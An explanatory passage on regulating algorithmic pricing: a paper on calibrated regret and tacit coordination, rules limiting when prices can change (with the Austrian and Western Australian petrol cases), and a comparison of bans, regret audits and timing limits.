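One paper examines outcomes in which no player gains from the information in the pattern of play. Such outcomes always exist, and a computer that knows the whole game can find one quickly. But the paper proves that, in some games, a broad class of learning algorithms can't reach one while keeping calibrated regret close to zero.

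A simplified version of the proof uses a choice of three actions over 200 rounds.

| Rounds | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 101 to 200 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Choosing the same action throughout earns at most zero. A learner with no calibrated regret has to choose action 1 in the first half, which earns 50. In the second half, it can stay with action 1 for at most 50 rounds before it incurs regret for not having chosen action 3, and it has to choose action 2 for the rest. It therefore earns at least 50 overall. The learner profits because its choices reflect changes in its surroundings. When those surroundings are another learning algorithm, the two algorithms' choices become linked without either sending a message.

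If the pricing software at two hotels learns that Fridays are busy, both hotels will raise their Friday prices. An authority that treated every such correlation as collusion would punish ordinary competition. Hartline and colleagues conclude that authorities should judge algorithms by their results and look more closely at shared suppliers and pooled data.

The paper has limits as a guide to policy. Its proof uses worst-case games built for that purpose, and other researchers have shown that some learning algorithms reach ordinary competitive outcomes in simple pricing markets. The paper also describes California's recent legislation as a complete ban on pricing algorithms. That seems too strong, because AB 325 applies only where there is a conspiracy or coercion.

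### Limiting when prices can change

Brown and MacKay argue that slow retailers discount less because a faster rival can beat any discount. If they are right, an authority could remove the difference in speed by making all sellers set prices at the same time every day, such as 6 a.m.

Suppose the two shops both charge 10, and shop B's software responds to price changes within minutes. If A cuts its price to 8, B matches it, and A's profit falls from 500 to 400. If both must set prices at 6 a.m. and keep them all day, A makes a profit of 800 by cutting its price to 8 before B can respond.

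Supporters like this rule because it is easy to enforce. An authority only has to check when prices changed, so it needs no code, cost data or estimate of the competitive price. They consider direct price controls too blunt and expensive for the thousands of markets that use pricing software. They accept that the rule would discourage firms from developing faster algorithms, because they think this kind of innovation takes money from customers without giving them a better product.

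Two governments have tried similar restrictions on petrol prices. From 2009, Austria let stations raise prices only once a day but cut them at any time, and in 2011 it limited increases to noon. In Western Australia, stations have to report the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep it for 24 hours from 6 a.m. Laboratory experiments had predicted that the Austrian rule would raise prices, but a study of actual prices found that they fell. It found no significant change in Western Australia.

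The rule makes it harder for prices to follow demand and costs. A bakery with 30 unsold loaves at 5 p.m. couldn't mark them down. If a rail strike doubled demand for taxis, a taxi app couldn't raise fares to attract more drivers, and some passengers would find no taxi. Supporters would let firms publish a schedule each morning with different prices for different times of day, which would account for the usual rush hour but not for the strike.

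Austria's rule would let the bakery cut its price, but it would also let a fast seller respond to every discount within minutes, which the limit is supposed to prevent. At German petrol stations, these quick responses became more common as margins rose.

A more serious warning comes from Perth, the capital of Western Australia, where petrol companies coordinated on higher margins under the daily limit on price changes. The limit may even have helped them. Patient sellers can keep prices high even if they can change them only once a day. At 10% interest a year, either of the two shops would gain by undercutting the other only if each price had to last about three years.

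Supporters reply that if sellers changed prices less often, they would need large and obvious price cuts to punish each other, which authorities could spot. That may be right, but the price cuts wouldn't be illegal just because authorities could spot them.

A daily limit would also slow software that learns in the live market, but firms could train their algorithms in a simulator first or use language-model agents, which need far fewer rounds.

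Supporters also consider banning software from using rivals' prices, while letting firms change their own prices whenever they like. They think this is worse for most markets, because an authority would have to inspect each algorithm and firms would have a strong reason to cheat. The ban could also raise prices, as ignoring rivals did in some of Wu and Zeevi's simulations.

### How the proposals compare

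| Proposal | Stage at which it acts | Access an authority needs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain properties | Initial programming, and operation if tests continue | The code or a working copy, ideally with past versions | High prices without punishment, and changes between tests |
| Audit of calibrated regret | Operation, after the firm has charged the prices | Prices, sales, the probability of each price and a range of costs | Sellers that could plausibly have high costs, short periods of high prices, and markets with little data |
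| Limit on price changes | Operation, as a guardrail on timing | The times of price changes | Patient sellers, and algorithms trained to keep prices high before launch |

None of the three proposals would catch everything, and they differ in who has to do the work. A ban requires an authority to understand the software, while an audit requires the firm to produce the evidence, and a missing record counts against the firm. A timing limit takes the least effort to enforce, but it applies equally to firms whose prices were already competitive.

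The proposals also do not settle what should happen after a violation. A kill function could stop the software, but someone would still have to choose the next price. If a shop fails an audit while charging 10, a court could order it to reduce its regret, and the shop could do that by charging 8. If the shop breaks a ban on punishing rivals, it could remove the punishment and keep charging 10 until its rival notices that it can now undercut safely.

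Combining the proposals can create new problems. An audit works best with frequent price changes and many experiments, but a limit of one price a day would prevent both. Under that limit, the 1.8 million rounds for the two shops would take about 4,900 years.
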